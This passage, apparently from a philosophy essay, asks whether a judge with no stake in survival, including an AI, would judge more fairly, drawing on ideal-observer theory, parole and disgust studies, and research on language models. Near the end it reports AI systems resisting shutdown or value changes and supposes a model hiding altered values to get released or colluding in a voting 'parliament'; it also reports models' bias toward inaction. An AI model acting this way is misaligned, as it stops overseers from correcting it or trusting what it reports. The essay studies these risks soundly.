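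A being that cannot die may still take sides, as Homer's immortal gods do at Troy. A non-precarious judge has no interest in its own survival and no emotions that depend on that interest, but it is disinterested in Firth's sense only if it has no other attachments. Firth also requires the observer to be otherwise normal, which means an improved human being rather than an angel or a computer program, and a non-precarious judge may not meet that condition.

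### Whether artificial agents could make moral theory more objective

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an "artificial moral advisor", software that would come close to Firth's ideal. If a user told it she cared about animal welfare, it would find a restaurant that met her standards. It could also question people who had no worked-out principles and infer some from their answers. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a version that uses several language models.

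The advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but its values would come from the user. It would always advise users on what they ought to do given their own principles, so a utilitarian and a religious believer could get different answers to the same question. It could correct mistakes people make in applying their values, but if evolution had distorted the values themselves, it would still apply them, and very efficiently.

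Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, has the more ambitious aim of making human moral theory more objective. People can correct their individual biases by working together, but not the biases that all humans share. Gudmunsen compares asking more humans for help with those to drying yourself with a wet towel. Aliens would be more useful, but since we know of none, artificial agents with values of their own could give people something to compare human morality with.

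Gudmunsen doubts that engineers could write such values into a machine, because designed systems generally aren't autonomous. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising method is to let artificial organisms evolve until they can respond to moral reasons. But then selection would again favor values that help the organisms persist or multiply. If the organisms had to compete for computing resources to avoid being deleted, they would be precarious too.

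Artificial organisms could still be useful as judges, because their history differs from ours and they may make different mistakes. If they saw nothing special about kinship, for example, people would have a reason to re-examine their own loyalty to family, though the disagreement wouldn't show who was right. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because artificial organisms that depended on one another might come to approve of returning favours for the same reason humans did, whether or not anyone ought to return them.

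### Whether only the living can know life

Jonas thought that a judge with no life of its own would not even recognise life in others. In an essay discussed in Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology*, he imagines an observer who knows all the laws of physics and nothing else. This observer would see a dog as particles that come together for a while and then disperse. It could account for every movement but would have no reason to regard the dog as a single thing, let alone as one that exists for its own sake. Jonas thought people can do so because they are living bodies themselves and have "inside knowledge" of what that is, whereas a disembodied god, as Di Paolo puts it, might still have doubts.

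Jonas's observer is ignorant partly because Jonas gave it no knowledge of biology. Sachs argues that the organisational theory can explain what physics leaves out. An observer that isn't alive could look for structures that keep one another in working order and figure out what would destroy the whole. Sachs concludes that enactivists don't need Jonas's appeal to lived experience for their scientific work, but leaves open whether they need it for a philosophy of nature.

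If Sachs is right, a judge that isn't alive could discover that a dog will die without water. It still might not know what thirst feels like, or see why the dog's death would matter.

Jonas's criticism of cybernetics concerns this second gap. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener made famous in 1948, studied control and communication in animals and machines. Its founders hoped to explain purpose by feedback, in which a system's actions change what it senses and so change its next actions. Jonas asked readers to imagine a person steering a torpedo towards a ship, where the purpose belongs to the pilot. If a device that detects the ship and adjusts the rudder replaces the pilot, the torpedo may follow the same course, but neither the device nor the torpedo acquires a purpose, because neither needs anything or acts to keep itself going. Jonas concluded that feedback may be necessary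 for purpose but is not enough, because it leaves out need and concern.

Even if Jonas is right that a torpedo doesn't care whether it hits the ship, it may locate the ship more accurately than any pilot, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without having a stake in it. Unless people have to care about a harm to recognise it, as they need a sense of humour to find a joke funny, Jonas's argument doesn't show that a machine is a bad judge of harm. It also doesn't show that no machine could ever care. Di Paolo distinguishes machines that seek goals from machines that generate values, and leaves open whether a system without a metabolism could generate them.

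### Interest, evidence and care

A woman with a dangerous illness has an interest in who gets treated for it. She also has evidence of what the illness is like, and a reason to care about people who suffer from it. All of these can come apart:

- A shareholder in a drug company has an interest in selling the treatment but may never have been ill.
- A man who recovered years ago knows what the illness is like but may have nothing to gain from any decision about it.
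- Someone who has never had a migraine can care a great deal about a friend's.
- A torturer knows very well what pain is like, and doesn't care about his victim's.

A judge with nothing at stake could be both less biased, because it has nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, and blind, because it lacks the evidence and the care needed to judge well.

Firth thought that a judge needs evidence but not love or compassion. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes his argument that these virtues help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which the ideal observer already has. Firth also gave the observer extraordinary powers of imagination. He mentioned the suggestion that people treat strangers worse than brothers partly because they can't imagine strangers' joys and sorrows as vividly.

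An observer like this would understand suffering thoroughly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that someone with no emotions or interests sounds indifferent, and that there is little reason to trust their moral judgements. One could also require the observer to be compassionate and wise, but anyone who keeps adding virtues may end up defining the ideal judge as whoever judges correctly, which doesn't help in finding out what is correct.

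Campbell defines the observer as someone who cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. This definition isn't obviously circular, since we can often tell whether someone cares about others' welfare without first settling what is right. But it assumes that the judge should be universally benevolent, and a critic can ask why anyone should accept that principle.

### A judge with no values

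Street gives a stronger reason than Jonas does to think such a judge might be blind. She argues that people can question one value only by relying on others. If so, a judge with no values could not begin to reflect. It could know every non-moral fact and never contradict itself, but would have no premise from which to conclude that anyone should do anything.

Such a judge could still be impartial in one sense. The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality as not being influenced, in some particular respect, by which members of a group benefit or suffer. A tossed coin meets this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons gets a family heirloom. The toss favours neither son, but it is the wrong procedure if he has already promised the heirloom to one of them. A judge with no values might know about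 the promise and see no reason to take it into account.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer would reply that reason can supply universal benevolence as the missing premise. If so, the judge could acquire a value just by thinking. But that insight would come from its reasoning, which mortal people can also do, and not from being safe from death.

### Where the judge's values would come from

Values that didn't come from staying alive would need some other cause. Street says that a dilemma like the one she raises for natural selection arises for any cause of our values that meets two conditions. First, the cause must influence our values so much that most of them would probably be mistaken if it had nothing to do with moral truth. Second, some scientific explanation of that influence must be better than the explanation that it tracked moral truth.

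Suppose engineers gave a program randomly chosen values. The program would have nothing to lose, and natural selection would not have influenced its values, but they would probably be worse than ours because they were all chosen without regard to moral truth. If the engineers instead trained the program to give answers that people approved of, its values would trace back to whatever had influenced those people, including natural selection. An angel might do better if its creator knew the moral truth and gave it true values, but that would be because of the creator's knowledge, not the angel's immortality.

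Removing one source of error therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment. When a shopkeeper stops pressing his thumb on the scale, the reading becomes correct only if the scale works. If a worn spring had been making everything seem too light, his thumb may have been cancelling part of the error.

Step 5 is true of present need, at least when the need is the judge's own survival. It is true of ancestral selection only if the judge's values don't come from evolved creatures or from selection among copies of the judge. Even where step 5 is true, the judge may not be less biased overall. Experiments are needed to find out how biased today's AI systems are.

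### One dose of medicine

A doctor in a remote clinic has a single dose of a medicine. It would lower her mildly ill daughter's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to zero, or a stranger's from 90% to 10%. On average, the dose would save 0.001 lives if the daughter took it and 0.8 if the stranger did. The doctor would have to value her daughter's life more than the lives of 800 strangers to justify giving the dose to her daughter.

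Suppose she counts it as worth 20. By her own values she should treat the stranger, since 20 × 0.001 is only 0.02. But if fear makes her think her daughter has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, the daughter's side becomes 20 × 0.1, or 2, and she gives her daughter the dose. Fear has caused a factual mistake, which a calmer judge could correct without judging how much a parent may favour her child.

Other judges could take the doctor's place:

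| Judge | Interest in who gets the dose | Evidence of what illness is like | Reason to care about the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Yes | Her own experience | Yes |
| An immortal mother who can feel pain | Yes | Her own experience of pain | Yes |
| A colleague who knows neither patient | No | Her own experience | Yes |
| A program with no values | No | Reports and measurements | None that it could recognise |
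| A program made to count everyone's welfare equally | No | Reports and measurements | The principle its makers chose |

The doctor's bias comes from love for her daughter, not from danger to her own life, so making her immortal wouldn't make her fairer. The colleague is as mortal as the doctor but has no stake in the outcome, knows what it is to be ill, and cares about the patients. So in most disputes, a fair judge can be an ordinary person who isn't involved.

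Adam Smith's eighteenth-century theory of the impartial spectator begins with people like this colleague. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Smith thought people learn to see themselves through the eyes of those who judge them. When they realise that actual onlookers may be biased or badly informed, they imagine a fair and well-informed one who has no connection with either side. In a slave-owning society, this spectator might at first consider only the slave owners' interests. Ben-Moshe argues that people can correct the spectator by imagining someone who represents no particular society and so has no reason to leave the slaves out.

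Smith called this figure "the representative of mankind", but mankind is one of the parties when human interests conflict with those of other animals. Every human has a stake in that conflict, so a judge that is neither human nor alive is most useful there. The program that counts everyone's welfare equally would belong to neither side, but its makers would have had to decide whether "everyone" included the animals.

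The case also changes if the daughter is as ill as the stranger. Someone who counted them equally might toss a coin. But common morality requires parents to take special care of their own children, though it also requires impartiality from people in certain public roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people would think it eccentric, if not monstrous, for a parent to regard her child as just one among millions. So what the doctor should do may depend on whether she is acting as a mother or as the person in charge of the clinic's medicine. A judge with no children could understand this, but only if it knew that parenthood can create duties.

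### What the judge would know on each view of morality

If moral realism is true, there is a correct answer to how far the doctor may favour her daughter, whatever any judge cares about. A non-precarious judge could give that answer without caring about either patient, just as a thermometer can measure a fever accurately. It would also lack one motive for getting the answer wrong. But it would need some way of knowing moral truths, which a secure existence doesn't provide.

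A judge with nothing at stake might also lack a realist's best evidence that pain is bad, which is the feeling itself. If it had never felt pain, it would have to rely on what others said and did. It could still learn a good deal, for instance that people pay for anaesthetics and will put up with a week of mild aches to avoid an hour of agony. It could then give pain roughly the weight that sufferers give it. But it would have no experience of its own to set against a debunker's suspicion that evolved creatures would call pain bad whether or not it was.

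On Street's constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's values. A program with no values would therefore have no reasons of its own to be right or wrong about, but it could still work out what the doctor has reason to do. Because it wouldn't be frightened for her daughter, it would compare 0.02 with 0.8 and conclude that, by the doctor's own standards, the stranger should have the dose. It would be less biased than she is about her reasons, even though it cared about no one.

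But suppose both patients are gravely ill and the stranger's father asks for advice too. The program might correctly tell the doctor that she has most reason to treat her daughter, and tell the father that he has most reason to get the dose for his son. On Street's theory, there is no further truth about who should have it unless the doctor's and the father's values would agree after reflection. If Korsgaard's Kantian version is right, and a judgement that is true from every standpoint settles the case, the program would still have to discover that judgement.

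A defender of the organic account could instead hold that each organism's good is a fact that others can learn. Vets and botanists already seem to learn such facts about organisms very unlike themselves. On this view, a non-precarious judge need not be blind to anyone's good, and it would have no fear or hunger to mislead it. How much it could learn depends on what that good includes. If the daughter's good were only her viability, her mild illness would hardly count, however miserable it made her, but if her good included how she felt, the judge would again have to rely on reports.

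The organic account still has no rule for weighing one patient's good against the other's. The judge could tell the doctor exactly what the dose would do for each patient, but without some further value it would have no more reason to give the dose to either than to throw it away.

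## What tests on people in need and on AI systems show

According to step 6, a judge with nothing at stake would be less biased than a living one. Researchers can test whether present needs affect people's judgements by studying people who are hungry, disgusted or thinking about death. If these needs have little effect, a judge without them would be only slightly less biased. Researchers can also put moral questions to AI systems, which have no metabolism and so never go hungry.

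### Hungry judges

The best-known evidence about hunger comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. The judges stopped twice a day to eat, first for a snack and later for lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and just after each break, but almost none just before the next break. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for each prisoner's offence, earlier convictions and time served, and all eight judges granted a larger share of requests at the start of a session than at the end.

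If two similar prisoners got different rulings because of when the judge last ate, at least one ruling was wrong by any standard that treats like cases alike. But the breaks gave the judges rest as well as food. When the researchers considered both the number of cases a judge had heard and the minutes that had passed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This suggests that tiredness from making decisions mattered more than hunger, although cases and minutes rise together so closely that the data can't separate their effects well. Danziger and colleagues think tired judges may fall back on the easier decision, leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings took about two minutes longer and needed longer written explanations.

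Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard doubted that the order of cases was random. People involved in the hearings told them that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners won 15% of the time, while prisoners with lawyers won 35%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers, but they did not report whether it was still as steep.

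In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used a computer simulation to show that even a judge who never got hungry or tired could produce much of the decline in favourable rulings. The simulated judge decides every case correctly. She wants to finish each session within an hour, so she doesn't start a case that looks too long for the time left. Cases that end favourably take longer on average. With five minutes to go, only 12% of the cases she would grant still fit, compared with 46% of those she would refuse. She grants 36% of requests overall, but would grant only about 13% of those that still fit. She hears the postponed cases first after the break, which raises the favourable share then.

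Glöckner accepts that this explains only part of the pattern. His simulated sessions began with about 45% favourable rulings, not 65%. His simulated judge also needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, while the real judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Without that foresight, the simulated drop shrank to about 15%, and it occurred only because he left out the last 5% of cases, as the original researchers had.

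He has another reason to distrust the size of the effect. Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, and usually call 0.8 large. The fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a *d* of 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested 2,142 participants to see whether mental effort weakens self-control afterwards, they found a *d* of only 0.04.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller decline in newer data from the same parole hearings. The researchers analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, and kept the cases at the end of each session. The share of successful requests fell from 60% to around 30%. Lawyers did not account for the fall, and there was little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner supposed. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study,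 so this isn't an independent replication. The researchers leave open whether hunger, mood or tiredness was responsible, and they cite a study of asylum judges who were *less* generous to the applicants they heard earlier.

Meier and colleagues also followed the prisoners afterward, and estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. So the harsher rulings late in a session don't seem to have protected the public, and the judges probably erred by a standard they would accept.

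Hunger doesn't always make judges harsher. Mehmood, Seror and Chen, in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, studied about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges over half a century. Daylight hours during Ramadan vary with the year and a court's distance from the equator, so they could compare longer and shorter fasts. Muslim judges acquitted about 40% more often during Ramadan than at other times, according to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, and each extra hour without food and water made an acquittal 10% more likely. Non-Muslim judges showed no such rise. Higher courts reversed fewer of the fasting judges' decisions, so the leniency doesn't seem to come from carelessness.

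Unlike a late lunch, a Ramadan fast has a religious meaning, and Mehmood suggests that the idea of clemency may explain the acquittals. The comparison with non-Muslim judges can't show whether this meaning or hunger was responsible, because those judges weren't fasting. But the study is evidence against a simple rule that hungry people judge harshly.

None of these judges had anything to gain from a harsh ruling. The castaway's thirst gives him a motive to take more than his share of the water, but refusing parole doesn't make a judge less hungry. The studies therefore concern how hunger or tiredness affects mood and concentration, and they don't test whether need makes people favour themselves. If tiredness is the cause, it can be remedied without a new kind of judge. Meier and colleagues suggest requiring judges to take breaks.

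### Disgust and thoughts of death

Disgust is more closely connected to survival, because it probably evolved to stop our ancestors from swallowing poison or catching diseases. Psychologists have tested whether disgust from an irrelevant source, such as a foul smell, makes people condemn wrongdoing more severely. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made judgements slightly harsher (*d* = 0.11). This means a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other person about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The effect disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments did not isolate disgust from other influences.

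Experiments that used tastes and smells had produced the strongest results. In one from 2011, people who drank something bitter judged moral wrongs more harshly than others, but only 57 people took part. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated it in several laboratories in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020), giving participants a bitter, neutral or sweet drink before they judged the behaviour in six short stories. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this attempt as a failure in its entry *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*. Every estimate was compatible with no effect, and some were in the opposite direction.

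A more recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), combined 101 studies and found a much larger effect, 0.40 on a scale very similar to *d*. But this is weak evidence about present need. Of the 101 studies, 49 were correlational, comparing people's existing levels of disgust and morality without making anyone feel disgusted. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, so unpublished failures could not lower the average. And it found that how easily a person is disgusted in general mattered more than how disgusted the person felt at the time.

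Thoughts of death come closest to a threat to survival. According to terror management theory, people defend their group's view of the world more strongly when they are reminded that they will die. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had just written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. They did not find the effect, whether or not the original researchers had helped design the replication.

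These experiments all involve mild needs. Writing about death is very different from facing it, and psychologists may not starve people to study how they share food. A castaway might still judge worse than someone with plenty of water. But a bad smell or a passing thought of death seems to have little effect on most moral judgements, so a judge that never experienced either would not have much of an advantage.

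These experiments found weak effects of present need, but they can't show whether ancestral selection distorted our values, because the people in both groups of each experiment inherited the same evaluative tendencies. Lasting differences between people are slightly more relevant to that question. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. The correlation was 0.23, so differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5% of the variation in moral judgement. An evolved disposition might influence someone's morality in this way even when nothing disgusting is nearby. But upbringing could also produce the disposition, and Landy and Goodwin point out that causation may run the other way. People who judge others severely may pay more attention to body odour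 or dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often.

### Why AI systems are an impure test

An AI language model has no body to feed, but it can still acquire evolved values from people, so it may not be the non-precarious judge of step 5. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of which people wrote. They then usually ask people to compare its answers, and adjust the model to give more of the answers those people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Putting one's own children first is an evolved value. If the text praises parents who do this, and the raters like advice that does the same, the model will learn to give such advice.

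Results from AI systems are hard to interpret. A model may recommend helping relatives first because it is repeating what people have written, or recommend impartiality because its developers trained it to. Neither answer would show how a judge without a body would think if nobody had given it human values.

There is growing evidence that more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) attribute this agreement largely to deliberate and expensive training, and note that a highly capable model without this training does not show it. So greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to lead a machine to human morality, and agreement with humans is not evidence that the machine has found the moral truth independently.

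Most tests of AI models also could not detect a bias that everyone shares. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. If nearly all of those people wrongly favoured their own group, a model that copied their judgements would score higher than a model without the bias.

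Step 6 also requires the judge to notice the morally relevant facts, and existing tests provide little evidence about this. Almost all the papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed gave models scenarios in which someone had already picked out those facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information and had them find the facts themselves. A model could do well on the other tests and still fail to notice, in a long set of hospital notes, that a quiet patient is in pain.

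Consistency tests are more useful for finding bias, because researchers can see that a model has contradicted itself without knowing the right answer. Snoswell and colleagues found such tests in 28 of the papers.

### Biases that researchers have found in AI models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people and checked whether the models were consistent. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's self-interest against the common good. When the choice was whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning that they favoured doing nothing even more than people did.

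The researchers confirmed this bias in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people. The later study used everyday problems adapted from Reddit. They also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, such a model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether she should report a friend's mistake, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about it.

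The models' altruism may not show that having nothing at stake is an advantage. The losses in the dilemmas fell on other people, so the models could easily recommend generosity without sacrificing anything. Developers also train models to sound considerate.

Whether omission bias is an error depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks some rules hold even when breaking them would do more good may find the models' caution correct. The tendency to say "no" is a mistake on any theory, because the nurse can't both keep quiet and report her friend. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably come from that training. The models show omission bias, as people do, even though they are free from hunger and fear, and training seems to have given them a tendency to say "no" that people lack.

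Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, examined how much AI models value different lives. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. For example, a model that is equally likely to choose saving one person in one country or two in another values each life in the first country twice as much. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

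GPT-4o has no country or relatives, so it can't have acquired this ranking by needing help from one nation more than another. The ranking presumably comes from its training, although its developers probably didn't intend it. A model that valued two lives equally should choose each about half the time, so a steady preference for one is evidence of partiality. However, choices between imaginary outcomes may not predict what a model would do if it were really distributing medicine.

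Both teams tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their exact results may no longer hold. If newer models match human intuitions more closely, as Myers and Everett suggest, stranger biases such as the tendency to say "no" may have shrunk. But a model that resembles people more closely will also share more of the biases that people have in common, which a comparison with human judgements won't reveal.

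Some AI models have also acted in ways that would keep people from shutting them down or replacing them. Myers and Everett describe instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. A system that has no metabolism and is not precarious in Jonas's sense could therefore still act as if its survival were at stake.

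### Choosing an AI's values when some of ours are suspect

If AI systems get their values from people, developers have to decide which human values to pass on. Dale and Saad treat this choice as part of the alignment problem, the problem of making sure AI systems act on appropriate values. They don't assume that evolutionary debunking arguments are sound. A doubtful argument can still give people reason to be less confident in a value, and an AI system might change its own values in response to a bad argument.

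The most sweeping argument concludes that all human values are hopelessly mistaken. If that were true, the alignment problem would be impossible to solve, because developers could not even make a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine. They might tell it to follow whatever moral theory is true, but choosing that instruction would already rely on a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind.

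Narrower arguments could help developers filter values. If developers want a system to act on the public's combined preferences, they might leave out those that rest on a debunked contempt for outsiders. If people turned out to be prejudiced against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible for their ancestors, developers might also have to include the preferences of those minds.

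Existing training methods won't do this filtering by themselves. A system that imitates people will also imitate their mistakes about debunking. Developers could show it only people who respond well to debunking arguments, but experts disagree about which responses are good. Human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because most people have never studied these arguments. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on the reactions of people who haven't studied them.

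Hiding debunking arguments from a capable AI system would not work either, since it could find them on the internet or think of them itself. If it first encountered them after its release, its values might change when it was already making important decisions. If developers exposed it to them during training, it might hide a change in its values so that they would still release it. It might even seek out debunking arguments against values it would rather not have.

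Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err toward changing its values too little in response to such arguments, because a mistaken response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. People may later be able to correct a system that keeps an unjustified preference for humans over other animals, but a system that decides the badness of death is an evolutionary illusion may leave nobody alive to correct it. Dale and Saad therefore want human overseers to be able to change a system's values, though they admit that a system may resist such changes to protect its current values.

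One proposal is a parliament of AI systems. Several systems with different outlooks would vote on each decision, and none could act unless most or all of them agreed. The hope is that an argument that misled one would not mislead the rest. Developers could make the systems differ by varying their design, training data or instructions, and human overseers could keep a veto.

Dale and Saad suggest a simple test with three copies of the language model GPT-4. Developers would train one to respond as a utilitarian, another as a defender of strict moral duties, and the third as a believer in common-sense morality. They would then give all three made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved without any connection to moral truth. Finally, the copies would vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. A single vote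 against would stop the killing.

This gives more protection if the members make different mistakes. If each had a 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But copies of one model learned from the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. Letting them debate would help overseers follow their reasoning, but it could also let one member persuade the others or let them collude. Dale and Saad therefore consider having the members vote independently, or setting up one chamber that debates and another that doesn't.

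If many models already lean towards doing nothing, as Cheung and colleagues' findings suggest, a parliament that can act only by agreement will lean that way even more. Dale and Saad accept that their proposal suits only decisions where waiting is safer than acting, which excludes combat and driving on a motorway. It may also exclude parole hearings, where a parliament that failed to agree would keep the prisoner in jail, as the tired judges did.
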